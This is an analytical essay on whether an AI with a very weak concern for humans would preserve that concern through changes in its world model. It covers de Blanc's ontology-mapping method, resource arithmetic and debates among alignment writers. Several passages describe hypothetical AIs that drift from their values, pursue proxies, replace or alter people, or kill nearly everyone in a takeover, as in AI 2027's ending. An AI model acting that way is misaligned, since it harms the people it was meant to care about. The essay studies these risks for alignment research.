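De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states were labelled. If the structures were identical, φ should match the models state for state, and if they were nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse of φ. With both maps, the agent can use either model to imitate the other. For example, it can predict an action's effect in the new model by converting the current state to the old model, applying the old table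 for that action, and converting the result back. The maps are good if such predictions match the new model's own table and if the two models also match on sensor readings.

To measure disagreement, de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). This is zero when the probabilities in Q equal those in P, and it grows as Q becomes a worse approximation of P. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the following total as small as possible, where the sums run over all the actions:

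Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how well the old model imitates the new one, first in its movements and then in its sensor readings. The last two measure how well the new model imitates the old one.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end.

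The program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total, a technique called hill-climbing. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, and de Blanc's program found several such solutions. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched new square 2 to old square 2 and new square 4 to old square 3, and split new square 3 almost equally between old squares 2 and 3. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests.

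The maps were less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Converting from the old model to the new one and back returned the end squares almost perfectly, but returned each middle square only about 85 percent of the time. Converting from the new model to the old one and back returned new square 3 as itself only 28 percent of the time. This is probably because the agent can see when it is at an end but can't tell the middle squares apart by looking.

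De Blanc's agent had only one goal. Suppose it also has a weak one, which gives old square 2 a utility of 0.001. The first row of this table shows the utilities de Blanc's φ produces. The second row uses a cruder map, invented for this example, that treats each of the three middle squares as half old square 2 and half old square 3.

| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
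| Utility under de Blanc's map | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility under the cruder map | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Under de Blanc's map, the weak value survives quite well. The agent will normally go to the right end, but if something blocks that square, it will go to new square 2, the natural successor of old square 2. New square 3 gets half the value only because φ divides that square between two old ones. If old square 2 had been worth 1 instead of 0.001, its value would have spread in the same way.

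A value's weight doesn't affect how carefully it is translated, because the total that de Blanc minimizes contains movements and sensor readings but no utilities. The agent can find the map φ before it considers what it wants. It then uses the same map for every value, so a weak value benefits from any work done on the map for the sake of strong ones. If U is a strong part plus w times a weak part, then U∘φ is the translated strong part plus w times the translated weak part, with w unchanged.

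With the cruder map, a value's weight could still matter. The map gets the sensor readings right, since the middle squares all look the same to the agent, but it predicts movements less well. The strong value is unaffected, because the right end is still worth 1 and the agent can plan its route with the new model. But if something blocks the right end, the weak value no longer gives the agent any reason to prefer one middle square to another.

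An agent that had found the cruder map after one run would have to decide whether to do nine more. If it cared only about the right end, it would stop. So even with a shared map, a weak value is translated only as accurately as the strong values need, unless the agent is willing to do extra work for the weak value alone.

### Translating one concept at a time

An advanced AI could hardly use de Blanc's method as it stands, and de Blanc said it wasn't practical for large ontologies. A model that describes the world with just a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a table matching two such models state by state would have about 10⁶⁰ entries. An AI would more likely translate its concepts separately, perhaps only when it needed them. Translating the concepts it needed for its other goals would then no longer automatically translate its concern for humans.

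An AI with only a weak concern for humans might still do most of the work of translating it, because an AI that has to predict people would update its concept of a person anyway whenever its world model changed. The concern would then need only a link to the updated concept. But the AI might lose that link, or link the concern to the wrong one of several new concepts, without making worse predictions.

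The discovery may also supply part of the translation. One critic of de Blanc pointed out that the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on velocities and also gave physicists rules for combining them and for calculating new ones from accelerations. An AI that learned a better theory of what people are would probably learn, from the same evidence, which things in the theory corresponded to the people it already knew.

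Arbital discusses another way to reduce the work of translating a value carefully. If programmers knew roughly how an AI would represent carbon, they could write a program that searched its world model for anything fitting a description, such as a thing bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The AI could rerun the program after each change in the model. The careful design would be needed only once, which would help a weak value as much as a strong one. Arbital presents this as a direction for research, since nobody has such a program even for diamonds. A description of a person would be much harder to write.

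A weak value might also depend on a single link, while stronger ones have several. Pärnpuu gives the example of someone who dislikes theft because they were robbed, dislike dishonesty and fear punishment. Their dislike of theft would probably survive the loss of any one of these reasons. An AI's main purpose may likewise be connected to so many of its plans and concepts that a mistake in one would conflict with the rest, and the AI would notice. A slight concern for humans might not have this support.

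Strong values could also influence the translation directly. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect an AI's other preferences to modify and distort any small preference, and they reject the idea that an AI with some human-like values has the full set at a low weight, ready to take effect once its other wants are satisfied. For instance, two translations of the concern for humans might seem about equally good, but one would leave more material for the AI's main purpose. An AI that didn't consider further thought worth the resources might simply choose that one. The weight of the concern would then affect its content, as well as the resources the AI devoted to it.

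A careless translation might preserve an AI's concern for people but make it less precise. The critic who mentioned relativity also imagined an agent that wants to reach the far end of a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and then discovers that the line really has a hundred. If the agent rounds each new position down to an old one, it treats positions 10 through 19 as the same. Another reader replied that de Blanc's φ can avoid jumping from one old position to the next because it uses probabilities, which can change gradually along the line. But rounding takes less work, and an AI that rounded its concern for humans in this way might keep people alive yet be indifferent to large differences in how well they lived.

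### From a milliwatt to 380 terawatts

If a weak value gets a trillionth of an AI's resources, the amount of thinking that share can support depends on the total. For an AI that runs on a 1-gigawatt data centre, a trillionth is one milliwatt. Over a year, that adds up to the energy a human body uses in about five minutes. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year.

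For an AI that used the whole output of the Sun, a trillionth would be 380 terawatts, roughly nineteen times what humanity uses and enough to run 380,000 such data centres. In less than a quarter of a second, that would supply enough energy for one data centre to think for a full day. At that scale, it's hard to see how a trillionth could be too little for careful thought about what humans are.

But an AI would probably go through many of its changes of concept early, while it was still in the data centre. If it considered only its current resources, it would devote almost none to humans and could lose its concern for them long before it had a star. A far-sighted AI would also consider the resources it expected to have later. Omohundro notes that a system uses resources once to improve its efficiency and benefits for the rest of its existence, so it gains most by improving early. Translating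 a value well has the same lasting benefit, so an AI also gains most by doing it early.

The far-sighted AI can't use future energy now, though, and its early thinking time is precious because everything later depends on it. If it devotes the whole data centre to thinking about humans for an hour, it may start using the Sun an hour later than it otherwise would, and everything after that may be delayed too. If the AI expects to reach that stage soon, and would keep its concern for humans only by doing this thinking, any delay shorter than a trillionth of all the future time it counts is worth accepting.

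| What the AI counts | Longest delay worth accepting | Energy used by the data centre in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 microseconds | what a human body uses in 5 minutes |
| The whole future, discounted by 1 percent a year | 3 milliseconds | what a human body uses in 9 hours |
| Five billion years, all counted equally | 44 hours | what a human body uses in 50,000 years |

These figures are rough illustrations, not published estimates, and a human body is a crude measure of thought. In the middle row, the discounted future is equivalent to a hundred years. If the thought would reduce the chance of losing the concern by only ten percentage points, all the figures would be a tenth as large.

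The rows differ enormously, even though the concern has a weight of one trillionth in all of them. An AI that counted the next five billion years equally, roughly the remaining life of the Sun, could justify the time for a very careful translation, but one that looked only a year ahead could not. So the argument that careful translation would take too long is weak for a patient AI with no serious rivals and much stronger for one that is impatient or in a hurry. Competition could rush even a patient AI, because a delay of 44 hours might let a rival get ahead.

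In all these figures, the concern is valued at exactly what the AI would spend on it, which may be too low. Households spend very little on salt, but most would pay far more rather than go without. If an AI's concern for humans were similar, with the first small amount of help mattering most, losing the concern entirely would be much worse than its share of the budget suggests. The AI would then have reason to think about it for longer.

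### Keeping the old concept for later

An AI that lacks the resources to translate a weak value carefully could postpone the translation. It could store its old concept of a human, along with the old world model and the data it had learned from, and translate the value once it had more resources.

Storage would rarely be an obstacle. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro listed a few exceptions to the rule that agents want to preserve their utility functions. One is when the function takes up a significant amount of storage and the agent deletes the parts it doesn't expect to use, but he thought this was probably not very likely. For an AI with a trillion terabytes of storage, a one-terabyte archive about humans would take up a trillionth of the space.

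One participant in the debate on slightly kind AIs suggested that a patient AI might postpone acting on most of its values in this way. It could begin with whatever strategy secured the most resources and leave everything that depended on its particular values until the far future, when it could make secure agreements with other AIs. This participant still expected competition to erode very small amounts of caring. Another replied that competition mainly removes agents that neglect long-run power, and that an agent can pursue power while keeping a slight concern for humans to act on later.

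However, a stored concept might become hard to use. De Blanc's method connects the old and new models through the agent's sensors and possible actions, so it assumes that these are the same in both ontologies. De Blanc left open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors. After many upgrades, an AI might have no sensor whose readings its old model could interpret. It would then need to keep some old equipment, or a reliable simulation of it, along with the concept.

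The more serious difficulty is that the people have to survive until the AI does the translation. It could adopt a temporary rule against doing anything irreversible to whatever its old model classified as a person. Following this rule would require only a rough idea of what people are, but the AI would also have to keep the Earth habitable. It would have to limit its industry there, for example, because waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth receives would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees.

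Sunlight alone would not be a problem for a patient AI. The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, and a weak concern for humans might justify giving up only one trillionth, so the AI wouldn't leave the Earth its full share permanently. But if it valued each of the next five billion years equally and gave up its whole allowance as sunlight, it could keep the Earth lit for about eleven million years. If it discounted the future by 1 percent a year, the allowance would last about eighty days.

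The AI would lose much more from delay. If leaving the Earth alone slowed the AI's expansion, even the patient AI would accept a total delay of only 44 hours for the sake of people, including any time spent thinking about them. If its concern were a billionth instead of a trillionth, it would accept about five years. So a patient AI with a concern of a trillionth might translate it very carefully, conclude correctly that it was about living people, and still find that protecting them required too much delay. It would then have a reason to look for a substitute that required less.

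## The view that the old value does not settle its own translation

On this view, an AI might think for a very long time about how to translate its concern for humans into its new concepts and still find several translations that fit equally well. More thought wouldn't help it choose, because the old concern never had to distinguish between them. The choice would have to depend on something else, such as the AI's other goals, a preference for simple theories or an accident of its design. The AI could therefore translate the concern carefully and still end up with something people would hate.

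### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The simplest case is the AI that makes diamonds and has just learned about carbon-14. Natural diamonds contain practically no carbon-14, so the AI gets the same total for every diamond it has come across whether or not it counts carbon-14 atoms. Its past judgements therefore support both ways of counting equally. According to Arbital, nobody could guess, without knowing more about the AI, what considerations it would use to decide what is really a diamond.

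Chimpanzees raise the same question about persons. A chimpanzee's brain is similar in structure to a human's but has a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can work out means to an end and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Even if we know all this for certain, we still have to decide how much to care about such a mind. Anyone who redefines "person" as a set of brain regions and abilities has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing, for chimpanzees and for many other kinds of mind that nobody has met.

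Arbital suggests that an AI might be able to transfer its value to the clear cases first, such as carbon-12, then identify the doubtful ones and ask its programmers about them. But it might also have trouble finding its programmers if it had learned that they are made of carbon atoms and its new physics contained only quantum fields.

Living people are presumably the clear case for a concern about humans. Doubts about whether chimpanzees count give an AI no reason to stop caring about people. The doubtful cases become dangerous only if the AI decides that they count as much as people do and then finds them easier or more attractive to look after.

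It can also be hard to tell which cases are doubtful. One researcher imagined a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To know which change matters, the robot has to know what people value in dogs and diamonds.

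In the same online discussion, another participant argued that an AI doesn't need a verdict on every strange case. It can choose plans whose results are clear, and it can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano even if it can't say whether some arrangements of molecules are people. This would protect people well if the AI wanted to stick to clear cases. An AI with a slight concern for humans might not, since the unclear cases could leave more for its other goals.

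### Keeping a value and dropping it are both consistent

An AI's wish to be consistent can't by itself settle how its old value should be translated into new concepts. Yudkowsky explains why in Arbital, using the example of people who value warmth and then learn that heat is the motion of particles. He describes three agents. The first still has feelings about warmth, doesn't know how they apply to particles, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third feels about moving particles what the first feels about warmth. The second and third are both free of inner conflict, so the wish to be consistent doesn't determine which of them the first should become.

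Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to resolve one's confusion by becoming an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. This is less convincing for a weak value. If an AI dropped a concern that made up a trillionth of what it wanted, its utility function would be almost the same as before.

He also thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code. Someone who decides that warmth is meaningless still has the old feelings, which can lead them to change their mind. An AI that acted on the same conclusion by deleting the feelings would have nothing left to make it reconsider.

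Yudkowsky lists "wanting" itself among the concepts that may need this kind of repair. People want different things at different times, and experiments can expose preferences that go in circles. He thinks it better to work out reasonably coherent preferences from these than to conclude that nobody really wants anything and that helping people is impossible. But this again is advice about what one should do, and an AI that concluded that humans have no real preferences could still be consistent.

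Wei Dai was less confident that a good translation exists even for human values. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a way of translating their values only if it seemed principled enough. But evolution put the human world model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to get from it to physics. In that case people might do little better than the robot that crashed while looking for coins. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions, and that people would run out of acceptable ones only if they insisted on a single possible translation. On either view, an AI has no reason to prefer the translation that humans would choose.

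Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, a blog post, treats this looseness as an advantage. It argues that people survive large changes in their worldview because they don't have a single fixed set of values. A person responds to a new idea in many moods and situations, some responses work better than others, and the results merge. If this is the only way to survive such a change, any AI capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, and one that rigidly wanted paperclips couldn't do the science that would make it dangerous. That premise is very uncertain, since the post's evidence comes from humans. If the argument is right, the AI's main purpose would drift along with its concern for humans, and that concern might shrink or grow.

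### "Existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences"

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied this kind of doubt directly to a slight concern for humans. Habryka was the participant in the 2023 exchange who suspected that all four of the main words in "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" were confused. His comments also appear in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*

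Habryka granted that an AI of roughly human ability, with roughly human concepts, might care about what existing beings want. He expected this concern to break down as the AI grew more powerful, reflected on it and went through predictable changes in its ontology. He compared it to the idea that it is important to have a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. That idea serves people well now, but would become unclear if they could copy themselves, edit their memories and run slightly altered versions of themselves. Dai had a similar worry. People mostly keep their everyday picture of the world and consult physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubted this would still work in a future with huge numbers of copies, or with group minds that have no clear boundaries between individuals.

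Each of the four words could change in its own way. "Existing" might come to seem arbitrary, and Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would end up giving beings alive in 2022 no special consideration over beings who could have been alive then. "Agent" and "preferences" might not refer to anything definite. Habryka said he didn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and thought an AI might be similarly unsure whether humans want things. He expected the result to depend chaotically on an agent's starting assumptions, culture and surroundings, so that even two humans might end up disagreeing about what kindness was. An AI might also take an idealized human as its standard and find that living humans match it poorly.

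Christiano took this as a claim that smart minds would become utilitarians who replace existing beings with something better. Habryka objected that nobody would need to become harsh or give up any of their values. He asked Christiano to imagine a pre-modern person who finds it strange that the people of the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people no longer think the concept describes anything, and they don't feel that they have abandoned the gods. Habryka himself still finds ancient gods "pretty cool". He expected future humans to look back in the same way on many of today's concerns for other beings, and he expected AIs to see an early concern for others that way too.

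The comparison describes well how such a loss might feel from the inside, but it assumes much of what it is meant to show. People stopped making offerings to the gods because they concluded that nobody was there to receive them. An AI that revised its concept of a person would still find eight billion bodies that talk, make plans and object to being killed. Yudkowsky's example of the Sun may be closer. People once believed that the Sun went round the Earth. They later learned that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that the Sun is an enormous fusion reactor, but they didn't conclude that there was no Sun. Whether "what this person wants" would still refer to something after the AI revised its concepts depends partly on how wrong a concept can be and still refer, which is a question for theories of reference.

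### What "getting what they want" could mean

Even if the AI's concept of a person survives intact, the AI still has to decide what it means to satisfy someone's preferences. One participant in the debate listed several things that "a human's values" could mean: the urges active at this moment, the goals the person would state if asked on the spot, the goals they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, some combination of everything they have learned to value, including unconsciously, or the result of a long process of reflection. That process could take many forms, and its result might depend on the details. The participant imagined an AI that chose the momentary urges, copied everyone's mental state at a moment of bliss and filled the universe with the frozen copies.

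Soares made the same argument about pseudokindness. He argued that an AI could satisfy people's stated preferences, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the badly considered preferences of people who haven't thought much about philosophy, and that the reading humans would endorse after reflection is a small target among these. He didn't doubt that an AI could work out which reading humans would endorse.

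On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list of what an AI might do if it devoted a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want".

| How the AI understands its task | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| Grant any wish within a small budget, with no safeguards | Humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction |
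| Keep people apart and limit the energy each wish can use | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Fulfil every apparent preference on a small habitable world | The world fills with cruelty, because spite and vengeance are preferences too |
| Govern by the values of the 2020s | People live under those values long after outgrowing them |
| Let people change, but push them towards the AI's own tastes | They turn into something the AI prefers |
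| Count nearly all life forms equally as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |

Their list also includes an AI that digitizes everyone's brain to save matter.

In five of the six rows, the concern is still for living people, at least at first. Those translations are faithful in the narrow sense, though most people would dread the results. So the list gives a strong reason to doubt that a slight concern would lead to a good future, but a weaker reason to expect that people would die. The number of bad readings also doesn't show how likely they are, since an AI might find some readings much more natural than others. Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples rather than predictions. They expect that an AI would either never start down this path or take a much stranger one.

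Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI wouldn't need a complete list of human values. In principle, its makers could give it a goal that refers to humans and whatever they are trying to do, including what they would try to do if they were wiser. This is easier than solving moral philosophy, but the AI would still have to interpret "humans" and "what they are trying to do" correctly, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think current training methods could reliably make it do so.

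### When other goals choose the reading

If the old value doesn't determine its own translation, the AI's other values may determine it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to people's wish to preserve nature. Even committed conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and people with mature technology would probably at least anaesthetise animals that larvae eat alive. People also hate suffering, so they would preserve an edited version of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would want to edit them too.

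The participant who listed the meanings of "a human's values" gave another example. Someone who loves their country's culture would probably change much of it if they could rewrite every detail. They would keep everything they liked, but other people who had loved the original might find the result abhorrent. The participant noted that friendship is an exception, since most people wouldn't want to rebuild their friends to suit their own taste, even with godlike power. But the participant argued that this restraint came from a long cultural process, and that no known way of training an AI would correct its values as much.

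None of these writers directly asks whether a weak value is more exposed to such interference than a strong one. The ambiguity doesn't depend on the value's strength, since the diamond-making AI has only one goal and still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. But an AI with a slight concern for humans also has other goals that could favour one answer, and they outweigh the concern a trillion to one.

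Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the AI is considering two readings of its concern for humans. Under one, people keep the whole Earth and all its sunlight, about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. Under the other, they live in sealed habitats that use little more energy than their bodies do, about two thousandths of a trillionth. The AI judges that keeping the Earth fits its old concern better, by a tenth of everything that concern is worth. If it simply adds up all that it wants, it will keep the Earth only if a tenth of the concern's weight exceeds the 450 trillionths of sunlight it would give up, so the weight must be more than about 4.5 billionths. An AI whose concern had a weight of a thousandth would keep the Earth, but at a trillionth it would choose the habitats even if the Earth fitted the concern far better. When a concern is weak enough, stronger goals can determine which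 reading the AI chooses even if one reading fits the concern better than the other.

The result would change if the AI set aside a fixed amount of resources for humans, as it might under a compromise between its values. Its other goals would then give it no reason to choose between interpretations that used the same resources, unless those goals also involved humans. Soares thought they probably would. He remarked that the obvious reason an agent wouldn't spend even a trillionth of its resources on something is that the thing is very close to something the agent likes better. Just as he would rather support fish that learn about friendship, an AI could spend the full amount on humans and still prefer altered ones.

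Some of the AI's other values might be hostile. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the pleasure that some people take in their enemies' suffering or in arbitrary power. The commenter thought it might be better, from a selfish point of view, if such an AI killed everyone. Christiano answered that he had never ruled out spite, and found it quite plausible that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He objected only to the idea that it would be almost completely indifferent to them. Someone later replied that training favors spite much less than human evolution did, because spite would hardly ever benefit an AI during training.

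A weak value may be safer in one respect. Habryka distrusted words like "agent" and "preferences" mainly when something optimizes hard for them, because an extreme outcome can fit the words without being what people meant by them. Another participant replied that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible. An AI with only slight concern for humans might be content to leave them alone, while one that cared about little else would search for the future that scored highest on its definition of helping them.

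### Whether reflection would still spare people

Christiano accepted that concepts like kindness change as people think, but he doubted that they would change so far that nothing was left for existing beings. He didn't believe that humans, given enough time to reflect, would stamp out 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures. Treating existing and merely possible creatures alike is distinctive of utilitarianism and rare elsewhere, as is the maximizing attitude that refuses existing creatures even a trillionth. Christiano also pointed out that human kindness is hard to separate from the thought that the positions could have been reversed, a thought that doesn't depend on any detailed theory of what an agent is.

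Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, also found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, let humanity die out to use the resources for something else. He could imagine ending some copies of himself to free resources, but largely because he would agree to it as he is now. He expected to want to keep alive people who didn't want to die, and thought many humans and aliens would feel the same. Many of them might also make binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so that their present preferences would still have effects even if they later changed their minds.

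This evidence is about humans, and people disagreed even about them. One commenter hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not be troubled by a future without chickens. Someone with that attitude could still let every living chicken have a good life. An AI with the same attitude toward humans would protect the people alive now, but might not let them have descendants.

Another reply was that an agent would not carry out a reflection process if it could foresee that the result would horrify it. An AI with some kindness at the start of its self-improvement would therefore try to make sure it was still recognizably kind at the end. This resembles the argument that an AI would judge translations by its present concern, and it has the same limit. Habryka expected that he, rather than the AI, would be horrified, because the AI wouldn't share his assumptions about ethics or his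 preferences about how to reflect. He said that many people he knew had reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, by steps that seemed fine to them and deeply horrifying to him. Foresight protects an AI from conclusions that its present values clearly reject, but offers little protection from a long series of changes that each seem reasonable, especially if the AI can't predict where they lead.

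Perhaps the best reply is that the AI may not need to choose a single reading. One participant considered someone who wants to satisfy the preferences of fish but can't decide whether this means making them feel good, keeping them in surroundings like their natural ones, or interfering with them as little as possible. Killing the fish is bad by all three standards, and the person can probably find an option that is better by all three.

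How far this helps depends on how the AI handles its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks three readings of its concern are equally likely, and that leaving people alone would score 0.6 out of 1 on each. A drastic plan designed for one reading would score 1 on that reading and 0 on the others, an average of about 0.33. An AI that weighs all three readings will therefore leave people alone, while an AI that acts on only one will choose the drastic plan designed for it.

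### Whose concepts should govern the help

Christiano's advice to consult people would let them answer in their own concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores how far such concepts could guide a much more intelligent helper. He imagines a series of humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want by the ants' own standards.

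Some of these humans perform only tasks that ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. When a disease strikes the colonies, these humans don't know what to do. Others have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

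In a later story, the humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred. They may do anything to protect it but may never change it, and they fill other planets with laboratories for its defence. The ants are safe, but they can never spread to other planets, even if they would have accepted slightly different hills in order to do so. Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is even meaningful, since ants that could understand the options would no longer be much like ants. If the Council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea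 of what is good for them.

Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is fully satisfactory, even though he assumes that the helpers are entirely devoted. The standard is lower for a weak concern. Treating the Ant Hill as sacred wastes most of what the helpers could offer, but it keeps the ants alive in a form they would recognize, and Conitzer allows that some people might find it acceptable. It also requires little interpretation, provided that the old concept matches something real. Conitzer mentions the awkward position of an AI that serves people who care what happens to ghosts and learns that there are none. The analogy is harsher than the human case in one important way, since ants, unlike people, can't tell anyone that they would rather not die.

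During the exchange with Christiano, Soares moved towards the view that AIs would keep people alive but alter them. He had first guessed that there were so many ways to care about weak agents that AIs wouldn't even warp people into unrecognizable states, and people would end up dead. He wasn't sure whether he would put his confidence above 90 percent. He changed his position because he thought a concern for existing agents might be a common product of more or less random drives. An AI with such a concern might also confine people and give them power before they had the wisdom to use it, much as teenagers might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they could. Soares could see an AI coming to grant people's wishes within a budget, but he remained much more sceptical that one would do right by them in the ordinary sense.

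## What could take the place of living people

The exchange with Christiano moved Soares somewhat towards the view that AIs would keep people around and alter them, though he wasn't sure where he would end up. Altering people is one of several ways an AI could satisfy a concern for humans that had been translated into new concepts, without leaving anyone as they are now. Most of the others would take fewer resources than keeping eight billion people alive on a planet, which would appeal to an AI that gave humans only a trillionth of its resources.

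### Features that have always come together

An AI might accept a substitute for living people because human features almost always occurred together in its early experience. Nearly everyone it dealt with had a human body, a working brain, memories, wishes and some way of expressing approval. Suppose training gave the AI a slight concern that tracked only one of these features. During training, it would have behaved as if it cared about whole people, and nobody could have told the difference. It would have to choose between that feature and whole people only later, once it had the technology to produce the feature without the others.

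*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, describes this problem in present AI systems. Developers try to train a model to help people, but the training data fit the goal of making people say they were helped just as well as the goal of doing what is good for them. Evolution produced a similar confusion. Sweet food used to be nutritious, so a taste for sweetness worked as well as a desire for nutrition, and people kept the taste after they learned to make sweets. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. Similarly, a game-playing AI that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin.

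Yudkowsky and Soares use the first two of these cases to explain how an AI initially gets the wrong values. Applying them to substitutes is an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that the text language models learn from separates the features of humans to some extent. That text includes letters by people who have died, characters in novels and essays about uploaded minds, so a model can learn to distinguish a recording from a person. But that doesn't make it care about the person rather than the recording. If its concern for people formed in conversations, where it encountered them only through their words, then caring about the person and caring about the words would have led to the same behaviour.

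### The candidates

Edited humans would be the replacement most like living people. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism. This AI preserves a version of humanity, but edits it to be more palatable. It might edit living people, edit only their children, or start from scratch. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the book's website, imagines an AI that values an unusual kind of symmetry, and supposes that humans happen to be wonderful examples of it. Even this AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer more symmetrical people, than to look after the present population.

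Creatures of this sort appear in one of the two endings of AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. In that ending, AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases and hunt down the survivors. The rebuilt Earth contains bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in something like offices all day, look at readouts of what is happening and excitedly approve of it. The AIs care almost nothing for what humans want, and they make the creatures to satisfy some of their other drives. The story illustrates how a drive that training formed around people could end up directed at something else, although it isn't about a slight concern for people.

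Habryka expected that if an AI extended consideration to anything human-like, it would take an idealized, *superstimulus* version of a human as its standard. A superstimulus is an exaggerated version of something that triggers a stronger response than the original, as sweets do with the taste for ripe fruit. For a language model, the ideal might be a process far better than any living person at producing internet text. Habryka called this example very speculative and thought that few such ideals would count as human by his own standards. An AI with this concern could neglect living people without being hostile to them, because they would be poor examples of what it cared about.

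An emulation of someone's brain would keep their memories, character and perhaps their experiences. If an AI digitized everyone to save matter, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and left the emulations to themselves in a simulated environment, the first to master that environment could rule an isolated cluster of computers as dictators until the stars die out. Everyone's body would be gone, but whether the people themselves would survive is disputed.

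Records could take the place of living people, but they would preserve only information about them. According to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also on the book's website, an AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains in amber or store a file describing how people's atoms used to be arranged. In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the dead "for future study or revival", and a memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants.

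The most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares know of in which humanity lives on after an AI takeover also depends on such records. An AI keeps the records, sends probes to every star it can reach and eventually meets aliens whose own superintelligence defends them. The aliens buy a copy and use it to run digital humans in a zoo, for purposes of their own. It would then be debatable whether everyone had technically died, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending. The AI in this story could keep the records just because somebody might buy them, without caring about humans.

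An AI could instead widen its concern until humans were a tiny part of it. If it decided that all life forms counted about equally as people, it might build the paradise for nematodes that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. There are tens of billions of these worms for every human, so equal shares would leave humans with almost nothing. A still wider class would include minds that could exist but don't. Habryka expected that he would come to treat such minds on a par with existing ones. Living people would still have a claim on such an AI, but it could create the minds it liked best, and those would have a claim too.

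The last candidate is a sign of humans, such as a message of thanks. Nobody seems to have proposed it specifically for an AI that cares only slightly about humans, but it follows by analogy with Arbital's agent that wanted only pictures of diamonds. If an AI's concern tracked the usual evidence that people were content, the AI could fill its memory with such messages. It might keep some people alive to write them, but a small program would write them just as well. The creatures in AI 2027 are a similar case, since the AIs keep them for the approval they give.

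### The cheapest thing that still counts

When several things satisfy a value, an AI that tries to get as much of that value as possible, or to use as few resources on it as possible, will prefer whichever takes the fewest resources. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with farming. People had no better source of eggs than chickens, so farms kept chickens, but in whatever conditions produced the cheapest eggs. Farmers also bred chickens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that they can't walk. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows.

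Yudkowsky and Soares direct this argument at people who hope that an AI will keep humans for the sake of truth or beauty. They allow that an AI that cared directly about people's welfare would be different, and compare it to people who put pressure on farms because they care about chickens. A slight concern for humans starts out as direct concern of this kind, but whether it stays that way depends on what the AI takes it to be about after its concepts change.

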